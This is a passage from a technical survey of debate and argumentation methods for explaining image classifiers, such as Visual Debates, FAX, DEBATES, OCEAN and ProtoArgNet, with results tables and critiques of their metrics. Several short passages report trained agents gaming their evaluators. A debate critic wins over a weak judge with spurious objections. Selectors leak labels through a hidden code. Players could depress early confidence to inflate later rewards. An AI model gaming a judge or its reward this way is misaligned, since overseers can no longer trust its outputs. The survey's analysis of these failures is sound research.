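Chen and colleagues concede that their faithfulness results show no significant advantage over simpler methods, such as examining a single state, and they do not offer the method as a definitive explanation of how a model reasons. Their stronger reply is that Latent Debate is better at detecting errors. It scored 0.79 at detecting Llama-3.1-8B's hallucinations, while the single hidden state that agreed so well with that model scored only 0.58. A copy of the model's verdict cannot show that the layers below it disagreed, and a debater challenging the verdict could make some use of that disagreement even without knowing what it was about.

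## Debaters that choose from a learned list of latent symbols

The methods in the previous section use fixed rules to turn a network into an argument graph, so no debater chooses which arguments to make. Avinash Kori, Ben Glocker and Francesca Toni introduced that choice in *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (first posted in 2022, published in 2024). They divide an image classifier's latent space into a finite list of symbols and train two players to pick from it. The proponent supports the classifier's label, and the opponent argues against it. In 2025, Kori and Toni revised the method with Antonio Rago and called it Free Argumentative Exchanges (FAX).

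The finite list makes training practical. With a list of 128 symbols, a player has at most 128 moves at each turn, instead of the infinitely many it would have if it could cite any point in the latent space.

### Vector quantisation

Vector quantisation produces the list of symbols. Training creates a codebook, and the nearest entry then replaces each list of numbers that the classifier computes. Suppose the codebook has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the classifier produces the activation (0.9, 0.3). Its distances from the three entries are about 0.32, 1.14 and 0.71, so it becomes (1, 0).

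This replacement discards the 0.3. It also erases differences between activations, because (0.6, 0.1) becomes (1, 0) as well. If the classifier's answer depends on whether the second number is above 0.2, the classifier will treat these two activations differently, but a debater who has only the codebook entry cannot tell them apart.

The symbol a debater gets for an activation also depends on how the researchers chose beforehand to measure nearness. Kori, Glocker and Toni tried both ordinary distance and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. With the codebook above, the activation (0.4, 0.3) is nearest to (1, 0) by ordinary distance but to (1, 1) by cosine similarity.

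In Visual Debates, the vectors are channels of the classifier's feature extractor. A channel is the output of one filter, so a symbol resembles a coarse map of where something appears. A training penalty pushes the channels to vary independently, which should make the codebook's entries more varied.

The codebook cannot classify images, so the researchers train a second classifier that takes only codebook entries as input. They call this surrogate (in the sense used earlier) the quantised classifier. It learns by distillation, which means that its training target is the original classifier's label. If the original mislabels a fox as "dog", the surrogate is trained to output "dog" too. Its penalty for each image is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the original's label. In the fox example, the penalty is 0.22 if the surrogate gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gives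 "dog" a probability of 0.1.

### Arguments, claims and utilities

An argument in Visual Debates consists of a symbol, a claim and a strength. To find the claim, the method hides every other symbol from the surrogate and takes the label to which the surrogate then assigns the highest probability. If the surrogate predicts "cat" from the symbol for pointed ears alone, the argument's claim is "cat". A player therefore cannot attach a false claim to a symbol.

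Strength is less intuitive because the method scores symbols in pairs. In each step, the proponent plays one symbol and the opponent answers with another. The method then estimates how much of the information behind the surrogate's decision the pair contains. If the pair contains most of it, the proponent's argument counts as strong (+1) and the opponent's as weak (−1). If the pair falls short of a threshold, the scores are reversed. The opponent therefore tends to lose the step if it picks a symbol typical of cats, and does better with one that fits several animals.

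At the end, each player makes an overall claim, a label based on all the arguments from both sides. The method then hides every symbol that neither player used and records the surrogate's label. If only one player's overall claim matches this label, that player earns a further reward. If both match or neither does, the reward is zero. A player's utility combines this reward with the scores from the individual steps, and the two players' utilities always add to zero.

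The researchers illustrate the game with a picture of a cat. The proponent cites the pointed ears, and the opponent replies that the fur suggests a dog. The proponent then cites the eyes, and the opponent cites the forehead and nose. Because the classifier labels the picture a cat with high confidence, the proponent scores +1 in both steps.

The original classifier's features supply the symbols and its label supplies the topic, but the surrogate computes the claims, the strengths and the label that decides the debate. The original classifier therefore has little to do with the scoring, and the winning arguments may not be the classifier's reasons for its label.

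### Training the players

Each player is a gated recurrent unit, a type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. The memory is a list of numbers. A turn goes roughly as follows:

1. A small network converts the latest argument into a form that the memory can absorb.
2. The recurrent unit updates the memory.
3. A policy network uses the memory and the surrogate's decision to give each available symbol a probability.
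4. The player draws a symbol according to those probabilities, and both players can use it in later turns.

After the last turn, another small network turns the memory into the player's overall claim. Neither player receives the whole image at once, so each has to learn about it through the arguments.

Drawing a symbol is a discrete choice, and the usual method of training a network by small adjustments cannot pass through it directly. The researchers use REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It plays a whole debate and then changes the player's parameters θ in the direction

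Σ ∇ log π(a | h) · (u − b)

Here π(a | h) is the probability the player gave to the symbol a when its memory was h, ∇ is the direction that would raise this probability fastest, u is the player's utility for the whole debate, and the baseline b is the utility the player expected. The sum runs over the player's turns. If a player expected 0 and got 2, every symbol it played becomes more likely in similar situations. If it got −2, they all become less likely, including any good ones, so the algorithm has to average over many debates to identify which choices helped.

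Two further terms in the training objective affect which symbols the players choose. One encourages each player to concentrate on a few symbols, to keep the explanation manageable. The other rewards each player for choosing symbols that are similar to one another but different from the other player's.

Training has two stages. In supportive training, both players argue for the classifier's label, and an extra term trains them to predict that label, which gives them some knowledge of what the symbols are evidence for. In contrastive training, they become opponents with opposite utilities, and the researchers drop the extra term because it would reward the opponent for agreeing.

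### Results by debate length

The researchers tested Visual Debates on three datasets: SHAPE (simple geometric figures), MNIST (handwritten digits), and AFHQ (photographs of animal faces). The main experiments used a small convolutional network and two well-known larger ones, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The next table shows how often debates of different lengths reached the correct outcome.

| Dataset | Codebook entries | 4 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
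|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE | 64 | 58% | 80% | 93% | 94% |
| SHAPE | 128 | 59% | 82% | 93% | 94% |
| MNIST | 64 | 52% | 64% | 88% | 94% |
| MNIST | 128 | 52% | 64% | 73% | 74% |
| AFHQ | 128 | 61% | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| AFHQ | 256 | 61% | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| AFHQ | 512 | 63% | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| AFHQ | 1,024 | 61% | 74% | 83% | 79% |

Longer debates are more accurate up to a point. On AFHQ, most of the improvement comes between four and six steps. The size of the codebook makes little difference on SHAPE, but on MNIST the larger codebook reduces accuracy at 20 steps from 94% to 74%. The MNIST result doesn't fit the researchers' suggestion that a larger codebook might help the players tell the two sides' features apart. The drop may partly be because a player with more symbols has more to learn by trial and error.

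It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the players learning to choose good symbols in the debate, because there is no figure for how accurate the surrogate is with random symbols. A longer debate gives the surrogate more symbols, so accuracy would probably rise even if both players picked at random. Irving and colleagues could make this comparison in their pixel experiment because they knew how well the judge did with random pixels.

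The researchers also tested debates that rewarded a player when the outcome matched the classifier's decision, regardless of what the players had claimed. At ten steps, these debates were right 89% of the time on SHAPE, 75% on MNIST and 80% on AFHQ, close to the results in the table. Precommitment mattered much more in the pixel experiment, where it restrained a lying player. A player rewarded for reaching the classifier's label has no such reason to deceive.

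Debates also agreed with the original classifier more often as they got longer. When the classifier was accurate, the two players also usually became more likely to agree on its label, although DenseNet-121 on AFHQ was an exception.

### The honesty hypothesis

Kori, Glocker and Toni hypothesise that both players converge to a Nash equilibrium in which they make true and honest arguments about the image. They take this idea from Irving and colleagues and rely on it to guarantee that the explanations are faithful to the classifier's reasoning.

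A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal chances for each option. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. A visual debate is a finite game because it has two players, a finite list of symbols and a fixed number of steps, so it also has an equilibrium.

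However, an equilibrium can exist without training ever reaching it. For example, two learners playing rock-paper-scissors can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back indefinitely if each keeps moving towards whatever beats the other's current habit. REINFORCE also adjusts each player using noisy results against an opponent that is also changing. The training objective contains the terms for concentration and diversity too, so the players are not maximising only the utilities that define the game.

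A fairly direct way to test for an equilibrium is to freeze one player, train a new opponent against it, and see whether the new opponent does better than the old one. If it does, the original pair was not at an equilibrium. The researchers conclude that they showed convergence experimentally, but their measures are accuracy, agreement with the classifier, agreement between the players, and the overlap between the players' symbols. Two players could score well on all of these even if a better-trained opponent could beat either of them.

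Even if the players did reach an equilibrium, they might not be honest about why the classifier made its decision. They cannot lie about which symbols an image contains or what each one claims, but they can still mislead through their choice of which symbols to cite. Suppose the earlier classifier outputs "cat" when it detects a sofa, but the codebook has no separate entry for sofas and the surrogate has learned to predict "cat" from ears instead. The proponent's best move is to cite ears. The opponent gains nothing by bringing up the sofa, because it has no symbol for it and the surrogate would not respond to it. Both players could be at an equilibrium, with every argument true of the image, and neither would have revealed why the original classifier chose "cat".

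The original claim of Irving and colleagues was about people judging statements, so it may not hold for a game in which a surrogate scores symbols. It also does not always hold when language models are trained through debate. *research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports that proposed solutions to mathematics problems became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions with harsh, spurious objections that a weak judge often accepted.

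The second hypothesis in Visual Debates is that the symbols divide into two groups at equilibrium, with the proponent using features unique to one class, such as a cat's ears, and the opponent using features that several classes share, such as fur. As evidence, the researchers report the split ratio, which compares the number of symbols that only one player used with the total number used. They say the players differ about 40% to 60% of the time, and the individual ratios range from 0.36 to 0.77. But the training objective rewards the players for choosing different symbols, so we would expect some difference whether or not the classifier divides features this way.

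### Free Argumentative Exchanges

FAX gives each class its own codebook, instead of a single shared one, and its own agent. A classifier that distinguishes cats, dogs and wild animals therefore has three codebooks and three agents. For a given image, the agent for the classifier's top label is the proponent, and the agent for its second choice is the opponent. They take turns picking arguments from their own codebooks, and both pick the same number.

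The agents record the dispute as bipolar argumentation frameworks (BAFs). A public BAF starts with only the label in dispute, and each turn adds one attack or support. Each agent also has a private BAF, where it records the other side's arguments as it understands them. At the start, the proponent's private BAF contains only supports for the label and the opponent's contains only attacks.

Earlier work on argumentative exchanges assumed that an attack for one agent is an attack for every agent. Kori and colleagues drop that assumption, so they call their exchanges free. In their example, two people are choosing a pizzeria. One suggests a place because it is highly recommended. The other objects that the pizza there has pineapple on it, but the first person likes pineapple and counts the objection as another reason to go.

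For images, each agent makes this decision using a private classifier that estimates confidence in the disputed label from a set of symbols. Suppose A is the set of arguments an agent already has and z is the new one from its opponent. If q is the agent's private classifier, the rule is:

- z is an attack if q(A with z) − q(A) is negative;
- z is a support if the difference is zero or positive;
- the strength of z is the size of the difference.

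If the proponent's confidence in "cat" is 0.70 and the opponent's symbol for fur reduces it to 0.62, the proponent records an attack of strength 0.08. If the same symbol raises its confidence to 0.74, it records a support of strength 0.04. The exchange can end when both agents are on the same side of a chosen confidence threshold, or when new arguments are too similar to earlier ones to add much.

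The rule ensures that each agent's private graph satisfies dialectical monotonicity, because the agent records any argument that raises its confidence as a support, never as an attack. As with the neural QBAFs, though, the property follows almost directly from the definition. It also describes the agent's private classifier, which is a different network from both the surrogate and the original. And the label depends on timing, because a symbol that lowers confidence at the start of an exchange might raise it after several others, and the agent would then record it as a support.

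The rewards also make FAX less of a contest than Visual Debates. The proponent's reward at each step is its own confidence in the disputed label, and the opponent's reward is the negative of its own confidence. Neither reward directly measures whether an agent changed the other's view or convinced a judge. Each agent's confidence comes from a private classifier, which uses the same memory that the agent uses to choose its arguments, so one network is involved in both choosing and grading the evidence.

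### What the papers measure

Both papers report a "completeness" score but define it differently. Visual Debates compares the outcome of the debate with the true label, while FAX compares the surrogate's output, based on the arguments in the exchange, with the original classifier's label.

| Comparison | Name in Visual Debates | Name in FAX |
|---|---|---|
| With the true label | completeness | correctness |
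| With the original classifier's label | faithfulness | completeness |

The bottom row contains measures of fidelity, by the definitions used so far. Correctness in FAX also differs from its counterpart because the surrogate receives the symbols for the whole image rather than only those the agents cited.

Kori and colleagues tested FAX on AFHQ and on FFHQ, a dataset of human faces, in three settings. The fair classifiers had correct training labels. The biased ones had training data in which the researchers had randomly switched 10% of the labels. The random ones had no training at all, only random initial weights. (The effect of the switched labels is surprisingly large: accuracy on AFHQ fell from 0.96 to 0.47 with DenseNet-121.)

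The researchers compared FAX with LIME, SHAP, GradCAM and DeepLIFT, four methods that highlight the influential parts of an image. Each cell in the table gives correctness first and completeness second, for the DenseNet-121 classifiers. The SHAP column uses DeepSHAP for correctness and GradSHAP for completeness.

| Classifier | Its accuracy | GradCAM | DeepLIFT | SHAP | LIME | FAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
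| FFHQ, fair | 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| FFHQ, biased | 0.61 | 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| FFHQ, random | 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.53 / 0.97 |
| AFHQ, fair | 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.78 / 0.99 |
| AFHQ, biased | 0.47 | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.91 |
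| AFHQ, random | 0.32 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.55 / 0.72 |

FAX has the highest completeness in every row, usually by a wide margin. It also has the highest correctness except on the random FFHQ classifier. But FAX is the only method that trains a surrogate across a whole dataset to reproduce the classifier's labels, so one would expect it to score highest when the methods are compared on how often they reproduce those labels.

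High correctness isn't always a good sign either, because a surrogate should copy its classifier's mistakes. The biased FFHQ classifier was right on 61% of the test images, while the surrogate meant to imitate it was right on 91%.

### Why an untrained classifier scores 0.97

FAX reproduced the random FFHQ classifier's labels 97% of the time, even though the classifier had learned nothing about faces. Kori and colleagues explain that completeness, unlike correctness, concerns the classifier rather than the truth. They are right that the score is not a contradiction, because an untrained network still assigns a label to every image, and a good description of the network should reproduce those labels, however arbitrary.

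The result shows that completeness reveals little about the arguments. The random FFHQ classifier did not learn to detect eyes or hair in training, yet its explanations scored slightly higher on completeness than those of the fair classifier, which scored 0.96.

The other methods' low scores in that row may count against one simple explanation, that the untrained network gave nearly every image the same label and the surrogate had only one answer to learn. If the researchers got those scores by running the same network on the highlighted parts of each image, a network that always gives the same answer would have given it for those parts too, and the scores would have been high.

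The table suggests a more worrying explanation, because the surrogate apparently predicts the classifier better from a selection of the evidence than from all of it. On AFHQ, the fair classifier was right on 96% of images, and the surrogate was right on 78% when given all of an image's symbols. If both figures refer to the same images, the two agreed on at most 82% of them. Given only the arguments from the exchange, the surrogate agreed with the classifier on 99%. For the biased FFHQ classifier, agreement rises from at most 70% to 100%.

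This could happen if the selection contains the answer. FAX uses the original classifier's top two labels to decide which agents argue and which is the proponent, and training encourages each agent to argue for its own class. The codebooks may also reveal the answer, because during training the surrogate receives symbols from the codebook for whichever label the original classifier chose. A surrogate that learned to recognise the "cat" codebook could output "cat" without learning anything about cats. FAX's surrogate cannot have relied entirely on this shortcut, or it would have agreed with the classifier on far more of the whole images. The published scores do not show how much the answer leaks through either route, but running exchanges with randomly assigned roles would help to find out.

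Leaks of this kind are a known problem when one network selects evidence and another classifies it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with pictures of boats and islands. The selector, Merlin, is given the correct label and shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The classifier, Arthur, learns to label sea patches "boat" and sky patches "island". Arthur then labels every picture correctly, even though sea and sky are equally common in both classes and so are no evidence for either label.

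Their remedy is a second selector, Morgana, who tries to make Arthur give the wrong label. Arthur does not know which selector sent a patch, and he may answer "Don't know!". If he trusts the code, Morgana can show him the sky from a picture of a boat and he will call it an island. He therefore has to stop relying on such patches, which forces Merlin to find features that really distinguish the classes. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that if Arthur, given Merlin's features, fails on only a small share of images even against the best possible Morgana, then those features fully determine the class on all but that share.

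The guarantee does not extend directly to the whole dataset. In one example, the classes are "one fish or many fruit" and "one fruit or many fish". Each individual fish appears once in each class, so it gives no information about the class, but Arthur can use fish as a code and fail on only one image in seven. A bound for the whole dataset has to include a measure of how differently the features cluster in the two classes. The experiments are also small.

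The opponent in FAX argues for the classifier's second choice, but unlike Morgana's, its reward does not depend on deceiving the surrogate. The surrogate is not trained to resist misleading selections and cannot decline to answer. Visual Debates comes closer to having a Morgana because its utilities are zero-sum, but that may not be enough to give a bound like that of Wäldchen and colleagues. They use counterexamples to argue that the debate game of Irving and colleagues cannot straightforwardly provide one.

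### Consensus and persuasion

FAX has two measures that apply only to debates. Consensus is the share of images on which the two agents' private classifiers agree at the end. The pro persuasion rate is the share of images on which the opponent's final output matches the proponent's initial output.

| Classifier | Consensus, DenseNet-121 | Persuasion, DenseNet-121 | Consensus, ResNet-18 | Persuasion, ResNet-18 |
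|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFHQ, fair | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| AFHQ, biased | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| AFHQ, random | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| FFHQ, fair | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| FFHQ, biased | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| FFHQ, random | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Kori and colleagues conclude that agents reach less consensus about the random classifiers, which they call uncertain, and that persuasion is also lower for them. But persuasion is higher for the random classifier than for the fair one in three of the four comparisons. These are both FFHQ comparisons and AFHQ with DenseNet-121, where the rate is 0.77 for the random classifier and 0.27 for the fair one. Consensus is lower for the random classifier in two of the four. The researchers do mention mixed results for random classifiers, and suggest that scores are high when the features happen to overlap at initialisation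 and low when they don't. This might be true, but it would fit almost any result unless the overlap were measured separately.

The persuasion score of 0.77 is also odd because it is higher than the same classifier's consensus score, which is only 0.26. Kori and colleagues describe persuasion as consensus towards the proponent, which suggests that it should never exceed consensus. The gap means that on at least 51% of the images, the opponent ended up at the proponent's starting position, while the proponent had moved elsewhere. It would be misleading to say that the proponent had won those exchanges.

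The two papers also interpret consensus differently. Visual Debates takes high consensus after a long enough debate to mean that the classifier's representations are unambiguous. FAX expects separate classes to have separate features, so it takes high consensus as a sign that information has leaked between the codebooks, and uses this to explain why consensus is higher for the biased classifiers than for the fair ones. But FAX also treats the low consensus for random classifiers as a sign of uncertainty, which is closer to the interpretation in Visual Debates. A consensus score of 0.5 could therefore mean a moderately certain classifier or moderately leaky codebooks, and someone judging a debate could not tell which.

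### Symbols without names

The researchers added the descriptions "ears" and "whiskers" to the cat example to make the method easier to follow. A real debate has only codebook entries, and its figures identify each argument by its codebook embedding. To make a symbol visible, the method enlarges its coarse map to the size of the image and lays it over the picture. A person sees a bright patch on the cat's face and has to guess whether the symbol represents the eye, the texture of the fur or the edge between them.

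Kori, Glocker and Toni acknowledge that symbols from complex images may have no meaning people can understand, and that interpreting the visual arguments is somewhat subjective. They argue that the symbols are still useful for studying how the model reasons. Such symbols may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether two classes share a symbol, but a judge who has to decide whether symbol 57 is good evidence for "cat" needs to know what it represents.

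The patches can also overlap, even when the players choose different symbols. If both players' symbols cover the cat's nose, for example, they might represent different properties of the nose, or the codebook might contain two entries for nearly the same thing. In the second case, both players would be presenting the same evidence, but the split ratio would count the symbols as different.

The argument format limits what a debater can do about this. In FAX, every symbol attacks or supports the label directly, and no symbol attacks another. The opponent can add evidence for "dog", but it cannot dispute what the proponent's patch shows, although players could do so in the informal photograph game. Kori and colleagues hope that hierarchies of concepts will allow more interesting interactions between arguments.

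They also plan to work with experts who could attach meanings to the symbols, and to investigate whether FAX can uncover shortcuts such as the sofa. The earlier paper had already suggested that visual debates help to point out shortcuts, but the later one still lists this as an open question. To make the arguments easier to understand, the researchers propose replacing quantisation with methods that identify whole objects. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) takes that approach.

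## Networks built to produce arguable symbols

In Visual Debates and FAX, debaters cite symbols that the original classifier did not use. A researcher who is free to build a new classifier can avoid this by making it compute its label from the symbols. For example, such a classifier might first detect whether a photograph shows pointed ears, whiskers and a collar, then compute its label from only those three answers. A debater who cites the whiskers would then be citing something the classifier used.

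The judge can also test such an argument by changing the answer for whiskers from yes to no and rerunning the last step. If the result changes from "cat" to "dog", it depended on the whiskers. With a surrogate, the same test would show only what the surrogate's output depended on.

### Concept bottleneck models

The base design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes its two parts. A concept encoder scores the input for each listed concept, such as "black wings", and a label predictor computes the label from those scores. The training examples need annotations for both the concepts and the label, and these can come from experts or another model.

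In many versions, the predictor gives each label y a weighted sum of the concept scores:

s(y) = Σ w(y, j) · z(j)

Here z(j) is the score for concept j and w(y, j) is its weight for label y. If "whiskers" scores 0.9 with a weight of 2 for "cat", and "collar" scores 0.8 with a weight of −0.5, they contribute 1.8 and −0.4 to the score for "cat". Each term works as an argument that supports the label if it is positive and attacks it if it is negative. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) point out in *GlanceNets* that once the terms are known, the image has no further influence on the label's score.

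Users can also intervene by overwriting a concept score and letting the predictor recompute the label. In Espinosa Zarlenga's example, a radiologist tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. A judge could do the same to check a debater's claim about which concepts mattered to the label.

### DEBATES

A concept bottleneck produces arguments but includes nothing that disputes them. Thauvin and colleagues' DEBATES system adds a dialogue between two agents that have different evidence. The prototype agent's evidence is the five training images (the prototypes) that most resemble the input, according to the image encoder DINO or its successor DINOv2. The attribute agent uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to classify each attribute as present, absent or too uncertain to mention. Both agents have access to the prototypes' attributes, but only the prototype agent has their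 labels at the start.

The rules permit five moves:

| Move | Who can make it | Permitted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a label | prototype agent | ask why, or argue against the label |
| Ask why | attribute agent | argue for the label, or drop it |
| Argue | both | argue against the conclusion or a premise, or concede |
| Drop a proposal | prototype agent | none |
| Concede | both | none |

The agents can make three kinds of argument. The prototype agent can argue that the image resembles a prototype of some class and therefore belongs to that class. The attribute agent can reply that the image and a prototype of that class differ in some attribute, so the label is wrong. The prototype agent can then deny the attribute if none of the similar prototypes matches what the attribute agent detected. Thauvin and colleagues wrote these rules by hand, so the system learns what is in the image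 but not what counts as an attack or support.

The following dialogue adapts the published example, because one turn in the original gives a prototype an orange beak that the set-up does not list. The six prototypes are three Sooty Albatrosses with black heads and three Laysan Albatrosses without. None has an orange beak. The image is most similar to prototype 1, a Sooty, followed by prototypes 4 and 6, both Laysans. The attribute agent detects an orange beak and no black head.

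The prototype agent proposes "Laysan", the more common label among the prototypes similar to the image. The attribute agent asks why, and the prototype agent cites prototype 4. The attribute agent objects that the image has an orange beak and prototype 4 does not. The prototype agent answers that the image also resembles prototype 1, which has no orange beak, so the image should not have one either. The attribute agent has no further objection and concedes. The prototype agent adds prototype 6 as another reason for "Laysan", then proposes "Sooty" and cites prototype 1. The attribute agent objects that prototype 1 has a black head and the image does not. The prototype agent has no similar Sooty prototype without a black head, so it gives up.

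A vote outside the dialogue picks the label with the highest score, which is the number of arguments for it minus the number against it. A tie goes to the label proposed first. "Laysan" has three arguments for it and one against, so it scores 2. "Sooty" has one of each and scores 0, so the vote picks "Laysan".

The transcript also shows weaknesses in the vote. One of the three arguments for "Laysan" is the reply about the beak, but its evidence is a picture of a Sooty Albatross, so it would have supported "Sooty" equally well. The vote also gives the objection about the beak full weight even after the prototype agent has answered it. Under a gradual semantics, the answer could weaken the objection.

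Thauvin and colleagues tested DEBATES on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs covering 200 species and 312 attributes, and on Flowers 102, for which a language model wrote the attributes. The main baseline takes a vote among the five nearest prototypes, without dialogue.

| Method | CUB-200 | Flowers 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototypes, DINO | 68.72% | 80.92% |
| DEBATES, DINO | 70.29% | 83.67% |
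| Nearest prototypes, DINOv2 | 86.65% | 99.67% |
| DEBATES, DINOv2 | 86.69% | 99.67% |
| CLIP with attributes from a language model | 56.13% | 72.19% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 80.1% | not reported |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes of image parts) | 80.2% | not reported |

The dialogue does not reduce accuracy in these tests, but it adds little when the similarity encoder is good. With DINOv2, it increases the number of CUB-200 photographs classified correctly by two or three out of nearly 6,000. DEBATES beats the concept bottleneck and ProtoPNet only with DINOv2, which already beats both without any dialogue.

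The better argument for DEBATES is that its dialogues exposed real faults. DINO treated all photographs of a bird held in someone's hand as similar, and likewise all photographs of flowers with a bee on them. Both encoders grouped together birds photographed at a feeder. These are shortcuts of the same kind as the sofa. Thauvin and colleagues removed 73 prototypes so that birds in the hand no longer came up in the dialogues, which eliminated 13 errors on the test set. The gain was small, but the arguments had suggested the correction, and it worked because the classifier really was using those prototypes. Other disputes revealed attributes that CLIP tended to detect when they were absent, and mistakes in the dataset, such as Yellow-bellied Flycatchers without the attribute "yellow belly".

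### OCEAN

Concept bottlenecks and DEBATES need someone to supply a vocabulary. OCEAN, by Teoh and colleagues, instead finds its symbols with slot attention, which learns to divide a scene into objects without object labels. A small convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features, and slot attention condenses the grid into a fixed number of vectors called slots. The slots compete for each part of the grid, and after several rounds each slot ideally covers one object. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the slots, so they must retain what the objects look like. The decoder can also draw each slot separately, so a player who cites a grey cube can show the judge a picture of it.

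An argument in OCEAN is a slot paired with a claimed label. In Teoh and colleagues' Consensus Game, two players take turns making these arguments. Each player has one memory for choosing slots, which starts with information about all the slots, and another for classifying the image, which starts empty and receives only the slots that either player has cited. The label therefore depends on the cited evidence. In the main version, the game ends when both players claim the same label with more than 70% confidence.

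At each turn, a player's reward is its confidence in the true label minus a fixed baseline. Teoh and colleagues also tried rewarding each player for exceeding the other's previous confidence. They dropped that scheme because players could keep their confidence low early on to make a later improvement look larger.

OCEAN's game is closer to a joint search than to a debate, because both players gain from finding the right label and neither has to defend a wrong one. OCEAN therefore learns which objects support a label, but not how to argue against one.

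The tests used computer-generated scenes whose labels follow rules such as "three spheres on the left". An irrelevant property tends to accompany the label in the training images and the confounded test images, but not in the unconfounded ones. The next table compares OCEAN with ResNet-18, which receives the whole image at a higher resolution, and with a plain classifier that receives all the slots.

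| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Plain classifier on slots | OCEAN | OCEAN's players agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, confounded | 93.1% | 86.6% | 78.5% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans3, unconfounded | 60.9% | 85.6% | 52.6% | 97.1% |
| CLEVR-Hans7, confounded | 90.3% | 86.7% | 77.6% | 94.6% |
| CLEVR-Hans7, unconfounded | 83.5% | 86.7% | 70.2% | 92.7% |
| Multi-dSprites | 83.2% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 95.2% |

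OCEAN is less accurate than both baselines on every dataset. On the unconfounded CLEVR-Hans3 images, its players agreed 97.1% of the time but were right only 52.6% of the time, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the label is correct.

Teoh and colleagues attribute the losses to the players' partial view of the image and to entangled slots, which mix an object's colour, size and shape so that a player cannot cite one without the others. But entanglement is unlikely to explain the worst result by itself, because the plain classifier also used slots and scored 85.6% on the same images. The way the players select and combine slots probably matters too.

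The game also recreates the conditions for Merlin's code of sea and sky patches. One part of each player has information about every slot, another part infers the label from the cited slots, and both parts get more reward when the inference improves. The choice or order of slots could therefore become a code for the label. The published results include no test for this, but on Multi-dSprites 21.6% of the slots players cited were empty, meaning they corresponded to no object. The players may just have played poorly, or the classifier may have been learning something from the choice itself.

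### ProtoArgNet

Slots are whole objects, which is too coarse for telling one sparrow from another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which learns prototypical parts, such as a beak, and classifies an image by how closely its regions match them. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025), in *ProtoArgNet*, keep the parts but combine them through a small network that they can read as an argument graph. The calculation goes as follows:

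1. A convolutional network divides the image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each with its own list of features.
2. The system compares 1,024 learned prototypes with every cell. It keeps the best cell for each prototype and then at most one prototype per cell, so no more than 49 prototypes can take part.
3. The small network combines these matches into one map for each class, called a super-prototype. The matches keep their positions throughout.
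4. The values in each map add up to the score for that class. Positive regions count for the class and negative regions against it.

For example, Ayoobi and colleagues painted the tail of a Baird's Sparrow black. The beak, eye, neck and upper wing supported the correct label, and the tail attacked it.

Ordinary training adjusts the small network's weights to predict the correct labels. Positive weights then represent supports and negative weights represent attacks, as in Potyka's equivalence. An extra training term pushes the prototypes apart. After training, the researchers replace each prototype with the closest patch from the training images to give users a picture of it.

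On CUB-200, ProtoArgNet classified 85.4% of images correctly, against 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 83.6% for the best of seven later variants. The difference was much larger on artificial images whose label depends on whether a triangle and a circle are at opposite ends of the same row. ProtoArgNet scored 99.8%, while the other methods scored about 50%, no better than guessing. They did poorly because they check whether a part is present but not where it is in relation to the others. All the baselines are prototype methods, so these results do not show how much accuracy ProtoArgNet loses compared with an ordinary network.

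The graph can also be made fairly small. Merging the network's 400 hidden maps between the prototypes and the classes into 24 with the *SpArX* method reduced accuracy on CUB-200 only from 85.4% to 85.1%. But these hidden maps are combinations of parts and have no names. A judge who wants to know how the beak affected the label has to trace its effect through one of them, which brings back some of the difficulty of reading arguments off neurons.

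### Deep Arguing

*Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) uses whole training examples as arguments. A clustering method first picks a few representative examples from each class. Each example is an argument for its own label, so it supports examples with the same label and attacks those with different ones. Every class also has a target argument that represents its label, and the predicted class is the one whose target argument ends up strongest.

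The network learns how strong these relations are. An example can influence another only if it is more exceptional, much as the argument that Tweety is a penguin overrides the argument that it is a bird. To measure this, a network computes d features for each example and compares them:

E(i, j) = max(0, average of [2φ(α(f(i) − f(j))) − 1])

Here f(i) and f(j) are a feature's values for examples i and j, φ is the logistic function from Potyka's rule, α controls how sharp the comparison is, and the average runs over all d features. Suppose α is 10 and two features have values of 0.5 and 0.3 for one example and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other. The two comparisons give about 0.76 and 0.46, so E is about 0.61. In the other direction the average is about −0.61, which the formula sets to 0. Two examples therefore cannot attack each other, which removes one source of the endless loops that Potyka warned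 about.

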